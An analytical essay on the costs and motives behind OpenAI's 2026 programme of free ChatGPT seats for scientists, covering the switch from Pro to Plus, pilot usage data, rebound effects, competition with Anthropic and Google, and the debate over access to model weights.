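A 20% efficiency saving across all of OpenAI's forecast inference spending would be worth $2.8 billion a year, almost 12 times the list value of all 100,000 seats. OpenAI probably saved less than that in 2026, since it made the cut partway through the year and may not have applied it to every model. But even a tenth of the $2.8 billion would exceed the programme's full list value.

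## What pilot participants used, and the change from Pro to Plus

The cost of a free seat depends mainly on how much researchers use it. By November 2026, OpenAI had several months of pilot data and decided to give new participants Plus instead of Pro. It said most pilot participants would have stayed within the Plus limits. If so, the typical seat was probably fairly cheap to run, and much of the cost of Pro-level access came from a minority of heavy users.

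### Applications and the lottery

OpenAI received more than 13,000 applications in the first 12 days. In a 10 August update to its launch post, OpenAI wrote that the applications represented up to 65,000 seats, which assumes every applicant would invite four collaborators. It had only 10,000 seats for the summer, so it held a lottery among eligible applicants and put new applicants on a waitlist. Those who lost the lottery remained eligible for later rounds.

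If every winner filled all five seats, OpenAI could accept only 2,000 of the 13,000 applicants, or about 15%. Demand was strong, but the product was free, so the applications are weak evidence of how many researchers would have paid for it or how much they would use it.

By mid-November, 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). That was twice as many as OpenAI had planned for the summer.

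### The November expansion

On 16 November, OpenAI doubled the programme's target to 200,000 researchers. The next round, described in OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, offers 50,000 new grants, each giving the recipient and up to two collaborators free access to ChatGPT Plus. Applications opened on 23 November. OpenAI dropped the lottery after feedback from researchers and now awards grants in the order people apply.

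The round could reach 150,000 people. Together with the 20,000 already in the programme, that leaves 30,000 places for later rounds. (Some coverage missed the change. In an article dated 3 December, 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, still gave the target as 100,000.)

If everyone gets a full year, the new round has this list value:

150,000 people × $20 × 12 months = $36 million

The free access probably lasts a year. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) gives that length for researchers in India, and Axios had reported the same length for the pilot.

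The table compares the new round with the programme as OpenAI first presented it. The last row uses the earlier estimates of what full use of each plan costs OpenAI, based on an assumed 75% margin.

| | Original plan, July | New round, November |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | up to 150,000 |
| People per successful application | up to 5 | up to 3 |
| List price per person, per month | $200 | $20 |
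| List value for a year | $240 million | $36 million |
| Cost to OpenAI if everyone used the full limit for a year | $4.2 billion | $315 million |

The new round could therefore reach 50% more people than the original plan, at 15% of the original's list value. If each of the 20,000 pilot seats came with a year of Pro, those seats are worth about $48 million, more than all the new ones combined.

### Why Plus saves money if most people wouldn't notice

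OpenAI said it switched from Pro to Plus because most pilot participants' use would have fitted within the Plus limits, and because the switch could extend access to more research teams.

These reasons seem at first to conflict. A researcher who asks the same questions of the same model costs OpenAI the same amount on either plan. If most participants would have fitted within Plus, moving people like them from Pro to Plus saves almost nothing on serving costs. The savings have to come from people who would have exceeded the Plus limits.

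The earlier example of 100 researchers shows how large those savings could be. In that example, 90 light users cost $17.50 a month each and ten heavy users cost $1,050 each, for an average of $121. The Plus limit is a twentieth of the Pro limit, so nobody on Plus can cost more than about $175 a month. The 90 light users wouldn't notice the change, but the ten heavy users would have to stop at $175, and the average would fall to about $33. OpenAI could then serve more than three times as many people for the same money.

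In this example, the switch cuts the average cost by 72%, while faster kernels and better speculative decoding might together save 20–30%. But the distribution is invented. OpenAI hasn't published the real one, so "most" could mean 55% of participants or 95%.

A researcher can stay within the Plus limits and still be expensive for OpenAI. One who used 90% of the limit every month would cost it about $158 a month, almost eight times the price of the plan.

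### The usage study

OpenAI published a study of the pilot on the same day as the expansion. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 participants. Shan works at OpenAI, Chatterji is affiliated with both OpenAI and Duke University, and Liao, of the University of California, Berkeley, is a paid contractor for OpenAI.

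The messages came from ordinary chats, ChatGPT Work and Codex, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers had software sort the messages by type of work and looked only at the results. Critics quoted by 许 pointed out that nobody could therefore check the sorting by hand.

Reading and learning made up 28% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication 27%. These tasks usually use few tokens. If a scientist pastes in a 10,000-word manuscript, the model reads about 13,000 tokens, which cost less than 7 cents at Sol's launch price. At a 75% margin, OpenAI would spend less than 2 cents to read it. More than a quarter of the scientists used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, which worried some of the critics because many journals restrict or forbid the use of AI in peer review.

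Scientists also used ChatGPT to develop ideas, and about 68% of them sent at least three messages for this purpose. They asked it to propose research questions in 23% of such messages, and in most of the rest they gave it a specific problem to help with or an idea to refine.

About a third of requests led to a follow-up in which the scientist asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer. The share was 38% for writing and 34% for research software. Each follow-up adds to the cost, but only a little if the scientist replies before the cache expires.

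### A rough cost for the average participant

The total number of messages gives a rough estimate of what an average participant cost. 智东西 puts that total at more than 580,000, or about 319 per scientist. The programme began on 29 July and the paper is dated 6 November. If the messages cover that whole period, the average scientist sent about 22 a week, or 97 a month. OpenAI had estimated six or seven a week for people who use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics. The pilot figure is roughly three times that, but scientific messages may be defined differently in the two counts.

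Suppose an ordinary chat message uses 2,000 new input tokens, 5,000 cached tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At Sol's launch prices, the message would be billed at about 4 cents, and at a 75% margin it would cost OpenAI about 1 cent. If all 97 messages were like this, the scientist would cost OpenAI about $1 a month. If each message instead started an agent task as large as the earlier bug fix, which had a list price of $1.60, the cost would be about $39 a month.

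With one agent task for every nine chat messages, the total would be about $5 a month, 80% of it from agent tasks. Even the $39 is well below the $175 that full use of Plus would cost, so OpenAI's claim that most participants would have stayed within Plus's limits is plausible.

These figures could be too low. They exclude messages that weren't about science, and they are calculated as if scientists used Sol rather than the more demanding Sol Pro. If the study covered only half the period, the monthly costs would double.

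### How unevenly scientists use AI

The shares for reading and writing weight every scientist equally, so they describe the typical participant better than they describe OpenAI's costs. Suppose nine scientists each send ten messages about reading, and a tenth sends 910 messages about code. Coding then makes up 10% of a scientist's messages on average, but 91% of all messages. Its share of the tokens would be higher still, because one request to an agent can use as many tokens as a hundred chat messages.

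Some evidence from the month before the pilot suggests that use was uneven. In its launch post, OpenAI reported that researchers used ChatGPT mainly to question ideas, learn, generate hypotheses and write up findings, and used Codex to write code and analyse results. It also reported that among the top 20% of AI users in each field, nearly 7% of requests were for tasks that would take a person four hours or more, compared with 3.5% among their peers.

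Even if the heavy users had sent no more requests per person than their peers, they would have accounted for about a third of these long tasks. If they sent five times as many, their share would be about 70%. But more than nine in ten of the heavy users' requests were for shorter tasks.

Use could also grow as researchers learn to work with agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, used OpenAI's data to study Codex users in general. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours had risen almost tenfold since the start of 2026.

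The change was especially large inside OpenAI, where the median researcher produced more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Academics are unlikely to match that, since OpenAI's researchers build these tools and work beside the people who know them best. But even if academics' use only doubled, a saving of 20–30% per token would still leave the total cost 40–60% higher.

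The pilot participants had a reason to move in the same direction. The 251 who answered a survey estimated that their work would have taken about 1.9 times as long without AI. They reported the largest benefit in writing research software, which they thought would have taken 2.83 times as long. That is also the kind of work most likely to require expensive agents.

Their estimates may be too generous. According to 许, Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville told Nature that people are bad at judging their own productivity, and that AI enthusiasts are worse. Participants had chosen to apply for the programme, and 98% of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. About 45% named the time spent checking and correcting answers as a difficulty.

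### What the switch suggests about the cost of Pro

The Next Web argued in July that cheaper inference let OpenAI give its models away. Less than four months later, OpenAI was reaching more researchers by giving each new one a much smaller allowance. This suggests that a Pro seat still cost OpenAI considerably more than a Plus seat, because the switch would not have freed up resources for additional teams if the two had cost about the same.

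However, OpenAI may have switched to Plus for reasons other than the cost of electricity and chips. It may have wanted to keep scarce computing power for paying customers, or to avoid giving Pro away when some heavy users would pay to upgrade from Plus. It may also have had to reserve capacity in case many more participants started running agents. A lower limit would help with all of these, so the switch can't show how much it costs to serve a Pro seat.

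### The heaviest users

The new grants cut a busy laboratory's allowance by much more than the difference in price suggests. In the pilot, a team of five with Pro had a combined allowance equal to about 100 Plus subscriptions, while a new team has at most three Plus subscriptions.

This may not matter for some work. Arthur Porto and his team at the Florida Museum of Natural History use AI to turn photographs of specimens into searchable databases. If Codex writes a program that sorts the photographs on the museum's own computers, the job might fit easily within Plus's limits. But if a model has to examine every photograph, token use grows with the collection, and the team could reach its limit quickly.

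The paid Plus plan doesn't include the Pro models, so if the grants match it, even a scientist who sends only a few very difficult questions a week would lose access to them. In its launch post, OpenAI gave the example of Barna Saha, Yinzhan Xu and Christopher Ye, who used GPT-5.5 Pro to develop a proof about how efficiently computers can solve certain geometry problems. Researchers doing similar work might send few messages and still need a Pro model. It's unclear from OpenAI's remark about Plus limits how the company treated their requests.

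The change applies to new grants, so existing participants presumably keep Pro until their year ends. For the first of them, that will be in the summer of 2027. If OpenAI then offers them Plus, those who depend on the higher limits or the Pro models will have to pay at least $100 a month at current prices to keep them.

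## Did the savings make the free access possible?

The savings made the free seats cheaper to provide, but OpenAI could probably have offered them anyway. When The Next Web wrote that cheaper inference "lets" OpenAI give its models away, it relied on four claims:

1. OpenAI's serving costs fell.
2. They fell for the products that researchers use.
3. The saving is large compared with the cost of the programme.
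4. Without the saving, OpenAI would not have made the offer, or would have made a smaller one.

The evidence mostly supports the claims about costs. There is much less support for the claim about what OpenAI would have done without the savings, and the argument that the savings made free access possible requires that claim.

### Which costs fell, and by how much

OpenAI's figures imply that faster kernels and better speculative decoding cut the cost per token by 20–30%. These savings apply to both ordinary chats and agents. The harness improvements apply only to Codex and ChatGPT Work, so OpenAI saves less on researchers who mostly use ordinary chats.

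The savings may not apply to the models researchers get. OpenAI didn't say whether the 20% cut in serving costs applies to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, the model it highlighted in the researcher announcement. It also released GPT-6 in September, so participants will probably spend most of their free year on newer models. OpenAI hasn't said how much of the kernel work carried over to those models.

A 20% cut across all of OpenAI's forecast inference spending would be worth almost 12 times the list value of the 100,000 seats. But the programme's small relative cost weakens The Next Web's case. If each seat cost OpenAI $50 a month, the programme would cost about 0.4% of the forecast spending, an amount OpenAI could have afforded without becoming more efficient.

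The savings could still have affected the number of seats. Suppose OpenAI had set aside $60 million a year, enough for 100,000 seats at $50 a month. Before a 20% cut, each seat would have cost $62.50, and the same budget would have paid for 80,000. Before a 30% cut, it would have paid for 70,000. On these assumptions, the savings would have paid for 20,000 to 30,000 of the 100,000 seats. There is no evidence that OpenAI set its budget this way.

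Some of the programme's costs don't depend on tokens, so faster kernels don't reduce them. OpenAI also promised participants training and access to specialists who would help fit the tools into their work.

### What the shared date can show

OpenAI published two posts on 29 July for different audiences, and didn't directly link the savings to the free access in either. It didn't mention serving costs in the researcher announcement. In the engineering post, it mentioned its billion users and more than two million businesses, but not the researcher programme. The closest it came to a link was writing in both posts about spreading the benefits of AI widely, and promising in the engineering post to pass savings on as cheaper and more widely available AI.

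OpenAI published both posts on 29 July and may have wanted people to read them together. The shared date doesn't show when OpenAI decided to offer the seats, or whether that decision depended on the savings. OpenAI must have decided before the announcement, because some institutions already had access that day. The savings also came before the announcement, and OpenAI described them as the result of "years of compounding improvements".

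The Next Web wrote that "the timing is not an accident" and attributed it to businesses turning against wasteful token use. That is a reason to publish an engineering post about efficiency, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would give scientists free accounts on the same day.

Better evidence would be an internal budget, a statement from an executive, or a planned number of seats that rose when costs fell. OpenAI has published no such evidence.

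### The best case for the link

The best argument for The Next Web's view comes from a line in OpenAI's engineering post that the article didn't quote, which describes "a compute-constrained world where model demand is growing faster than capacity". If that is right, OpenAI is limited mainly by chips rather than money, and it can add free users without displacing paying customers only if it gets more chips or does more with those it has.

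If OpenAI's chips were all in use and it cut the computing needed for each request by 20%, a fifth of its capacity would become free. The researchers would need only about one-fiftieth of that freed capacity at $50 a seat, or about one-twelfth at $200 a seat.

This argument explains how the savings could matter to a company that can easily afford the programme. It also fits OpenAI's statement in November that giving new participants Plus instead of Pro could extend access to more research teams. But it shows only that OpenAI had capacity for the researchers. OpenAI could have used that capacity for paying customers or its own research, so giving some of it to scientists was a separate choice.

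Rising demand may also have quickly used up the freed capacity. A 20% cut in the computing needed per request lets the same chips handle 25% more requests. OpenAI's quarterly revenue grew by about 75% between the first and third quarters of 2026. If demand for computing grew at the same rate, it would have filled the extra capacity in less than two and a half months. Because OpenAI was also cutting prices, token use probably grew faster than revenue.

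### Why cheaper agents may not cost less in total

Economists call it a "rebound effect" when people use more of something because it has become cheaper. If the cost per token falls by 30% and people use 43% more tokens, the total cost is about the same as before.

On 30 July, OpenAI cut Luna's input price from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens, so a company with a fixed budget could buy five times as many input tokens. The cut doesn't change what researchers with free access pay, so they will use more only if OpenAI raises their limits, or if the agents become good enough or fast enough to be worth giving more work.

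The second effect can be strong. OpenAI staff's use of agent tokens rose 22-fold over six months, and QbitAI concluded from this that people use AI more as it becomes cheaper and better. QbitAI attributed the figure to OpenAI's report on its efficiency work, but it isn't in the engineering post. OpenAI published it on 9 July in its launch post for GPT-5.6.

A 22-fold rise in six months means use doubled about every 40 days. At that pace, growth in use would offset a 30% saving per token in three weeks. Even with the saving, OpenAI would spend about 15 times as much on these tokens at the end of the six months as it did at the start.

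The figure isn't good evidence about price, though. OpenAI's employees presumably don't pay for their tokens, so better models and new ways of working are more likely explanations for the growth. The figure also covers staff in sales, marketing and other departments as well as researchers, all at a company with good reason to encourage use. OpenAI cautioned that the numbers measure adoption, not research progress. Academics' use will probably grow much more slowly, but growth of only 43% would cancel the saving.

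New features can have the same effect. GPT-5.6 introduced a setting called ultra, which by default has four agents work on a task in parallel. In ChatGPT Work, only Pro and Enterprise users could use it. If each agent used as many tokens as one agent working alone, a task would cost 2.8 times as much as it did with one agent before a 30% saving per token. A scientist with Pro-level access could therefore cancel the efficiency gain by turning on ultra.

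However heavily a researcher uses agents, though, the usage limit still caps the cost of the seat.

### What OpenAI gave away before the savings

OpenAI began giving away subscriptions in 2024, before it had the savings from cheaper inference, and the giveaways included the $200 Pro plan. This suggests that the savings weren't what made free access possible.

- **December 2024:** When it launched Pro, OpenAI gave free subscriptions to ten medical researchers at leading US institutions, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Pro*. Bhaskar (2024) reported that it planned to expand the grants as Pro reached other regions. A month later, Altman said the company was losing money on the plan.
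- **March 2025:** In OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025), the company promised 15 research institutions $50 million in grants, computing and access to its models. It later counted this money toward its commitment of more than $250 million to outside research, so up to a fifth of that commitment dates from 16 months before the engineering post.
- **Spring 2025:** OpenAI made Plus free for college students in the United States and Canada until the end of May. It called the offer "an experimental consumer program", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's $20 ChatGPT Plus is now free for college students*.
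- **March 2026:** OpenAI offered six months of Pro, worth $1,200 at list price, to people who maintain important open-source software. On OpenAI's forum, a member of the team behind Discourse, a program for running online forums, reported in *Codex for Open Source* (2026) that several colleagues had been accepted.

OpenAI also gave free Plus accounts to teachers and students in India, according to Beebom. It has a separate Researcher Access Program that offers credits for using its models through other software, according to R&D World.

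These offers show that OpenAI didn't need the savings it reported in July 2026 to give away expensive subscriptions. They are weaker evidence that it didn't need them for a programme as large as the one for researchers. Ten accounts cost almost nothing, and OpenAI hasn't said how many software maintainers it accepted. The student offer was open to far more than 100,000 people, but it lasted only about two months and covered a cheaper plan. If 600,000 students had used it for two months, its list value would have been $24 million, the same as a year of Plus for 100,000 researchers.

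The Next Web could still be right if earlier efficiency gains paid for the earlier giveaways, which is plausible because OpenAI has been cutting its costs for years. The free seats would then depend on a long decline in the cost of AI, and the improvements OpenAI described in July are only the latest part of that decline.

### Competition with Anthropic and Google

Several of OpenAI's giveaways came soon after similar offers from Anthropic. The student offer followed Claude for Education, Anthropic's product for universities. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Codex for Open Source* that the offer to software maintainers came about a week after Anthropic promised them six months of its own $200 plan. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI offers open-source maintainers six months of free ChatGPT Pro*, OpenAI also let people who preferred competing coding tools apply, which would make sense if it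 wanted to win them over.

The researcher programme fits this pattern too. Anthropic had given scientists free credits since May 2025, and by early July 2026 it was offering research labs a discounted subscription, as CFOtech US reported. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* then announced 10,000 places for scientists, the same number as OpenAI's summer round. A standard seat is free for a year, and a premium seat, with five times the usage limit, costs $15 a month. Laboratories that need more can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project.

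Anthropic's seats usually cost $20 or $100 a month, according to *Claude Team for Scientists*, a University of Maryland staff guide. The table compares them with OpenAI's offers.

| Offer to scientists | Usual price, per month | Price to scientists | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | about $200 | free | 10,000 at first, 100,000 planned |
| OpenAI, November | $20 | free | up to 150,000 |
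| Anthropic, standard seat | $20 | free | 10,000 at first, including premium seats |
| Anthropic, premium seat | $100 | $15 | included above |

In July, OpenAI's free subscription was worth far more than any standard subscription Anthropic gave away. By November, both companies were giving scientists a plan that normally costs $20 a month. OpenAI may have found that it could compete without giving everyone Pro, though it did not give this as a reason for the change.

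Google also offered scientists support in 2026, mostly money and computing. In February, Google (2026) announced $30 million for projects that use AI in health, crisis response and environmental science. Google Cloud (2026) later committed $40 million in tokens and cloud credits to researchers in the US government's Genesis Mission, which OpenAI also supports. Google's *Gemini for Science* introduced experimental tools for tasks such as generating hypotheses.

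Competition therefore explains why three companies with different hardware and software all made offers to scientists in the same year, which OpenAI's kernels can't explain. The pattern doesn't prove that competition was the cause, though. AI companies announce something almost every week, so most OpenAI offers will come soon after one from Anthropic. Competition also doesn't explain why OpenAI planned ten times as many places as Anthropic had opened, and lower costs could have made it easier to offer more than a competitor.

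### Future customers, feedback and the mission

Anthropic is open about wanting scientists to become paying customers. It invites them to "start free" and "scale up as your projects demand it" on the page for its *Claude Team plan for scientists*. Anthropic may also return a group to normal prices after 90 days without activity, according to the University of Maryland guide. OpenAI hasn't described its programme this way, but it could also gain paying customers from it.

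By a rough calculation, OpenAI would break even if about 36% of participants bought the $200-a-month plan for a year after their free year. This assumes that a free seat costs $50 a month to run, or $600 for the year, and that OpenAI keeps 70% of the subscription price after running the models, or $1,680 per subscriber. Before a 20% cut in serving costs, both the free seat and the paid plan would have cost more to run, and the break-even share would have been 50%. Both shares are high, although sales to participants' colleagues and universities would lower them. Under this explanation, the savings make the free seats a better investment, but OpenAI offers them for the future revenue.

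OpenAI also wants to learn from the participants, and wrote in the announcement that their feedback would show where its models "fall short". Outlook Business made the same point and suggested that the feedback could help OpenAI improve later versions. OpenAI has already learned from the pilot where experts are least willing to accept a first answer. Liao and colleagues, who studied the pilot, compared seven scientific fields and three age groups and found that within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when a request needed more expertise. A survey of the general public couldn't have shown this, which is a good reason to give accounts to scientists in particular.

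OpenAI explains the free access by its mission to make advanced AI benefit everyone. According to Outlook Business, Altman wrote that the company was close to models that would greatly speed up discovery, and that the best approach was to "empower scientists". There is no reason to think this explanation is insincere. But OpenAI also cited its mission for the giveaway in India and for the efficiency work, so the mission can't explain why this programme began in July 2026 or why it had 100,000 places.

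OpenAI could have had all these motives at once, and none of them depends on the savings. The savings would have made it cheaper to act on each one.

### Dependence on one company

The Next Web worried mainly that the programme's free tools would make scientists more dependent on OpenAI just as the company learned to run them for less. A laboratory might spend a year building its analyses around Codex, then lose its free access. It would have to pay, move its work to another company's product, or go back to its old methods.

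OpenAI hasn't answered this objection directly. It has said that it doesn't want to decide which scientific problems deserve attention, and that researchers should pursue "the questions they know best", but this doesn't address who controls the tools. It also promises not to train on participants' data by default, which protects their unpublished work but doesn't make it easier for them to leave.

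Some features of the programme reduce the risk. ChatGPT connects to outside services such as Zotero, which stores references, and GitHub, which stores code. Researchers who keep their material there can take it to another AI system. OpenAI has also published the code of its agent harness, whereas Anthropic hasn't published Claude Code's, according to The Next Web. But the harness is of limited use without a good model, and OpenAI can change or withdraw the models that participants rely on.

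Scientists could also switch to a competitor, though a mathematician could move to Anthropic more easily than a biologist could. When Anthropic announced its free seats, it limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models because its more capable Fable models blocked professional biology and drug-development requests.

### No access to model weights

Researchers who study AI itself have a different objection. According to Axios, they want the models' weights and training data. A ChatGPT account lets them see a model's answers but not the calculations behind them. Without that access, they argue, it is harder to evaluate models independently, reproduce results and study safety.

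OpenAI and Anthropic replied that restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse. OpenAI's description of its safeguards for GPT-5.6 supports this. The company combines protections trained into the model with real-time checks, monitoring and action against accounts. Someone who ran the weights on their own computers would bypass all but the trained-in protections, and could try to remove those with further training.

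That is a good argument against letting anyone download the weights, but a less convincing reason to refuse all deeper access. OpenAI could, for example, let approved researchers inspect a model on computers it controls.

Cheaper inference matters little to this dispute. OpenAI would pay nothing to serve its models if researchers ran them on their own hardware, but it still doesn't release the weights.
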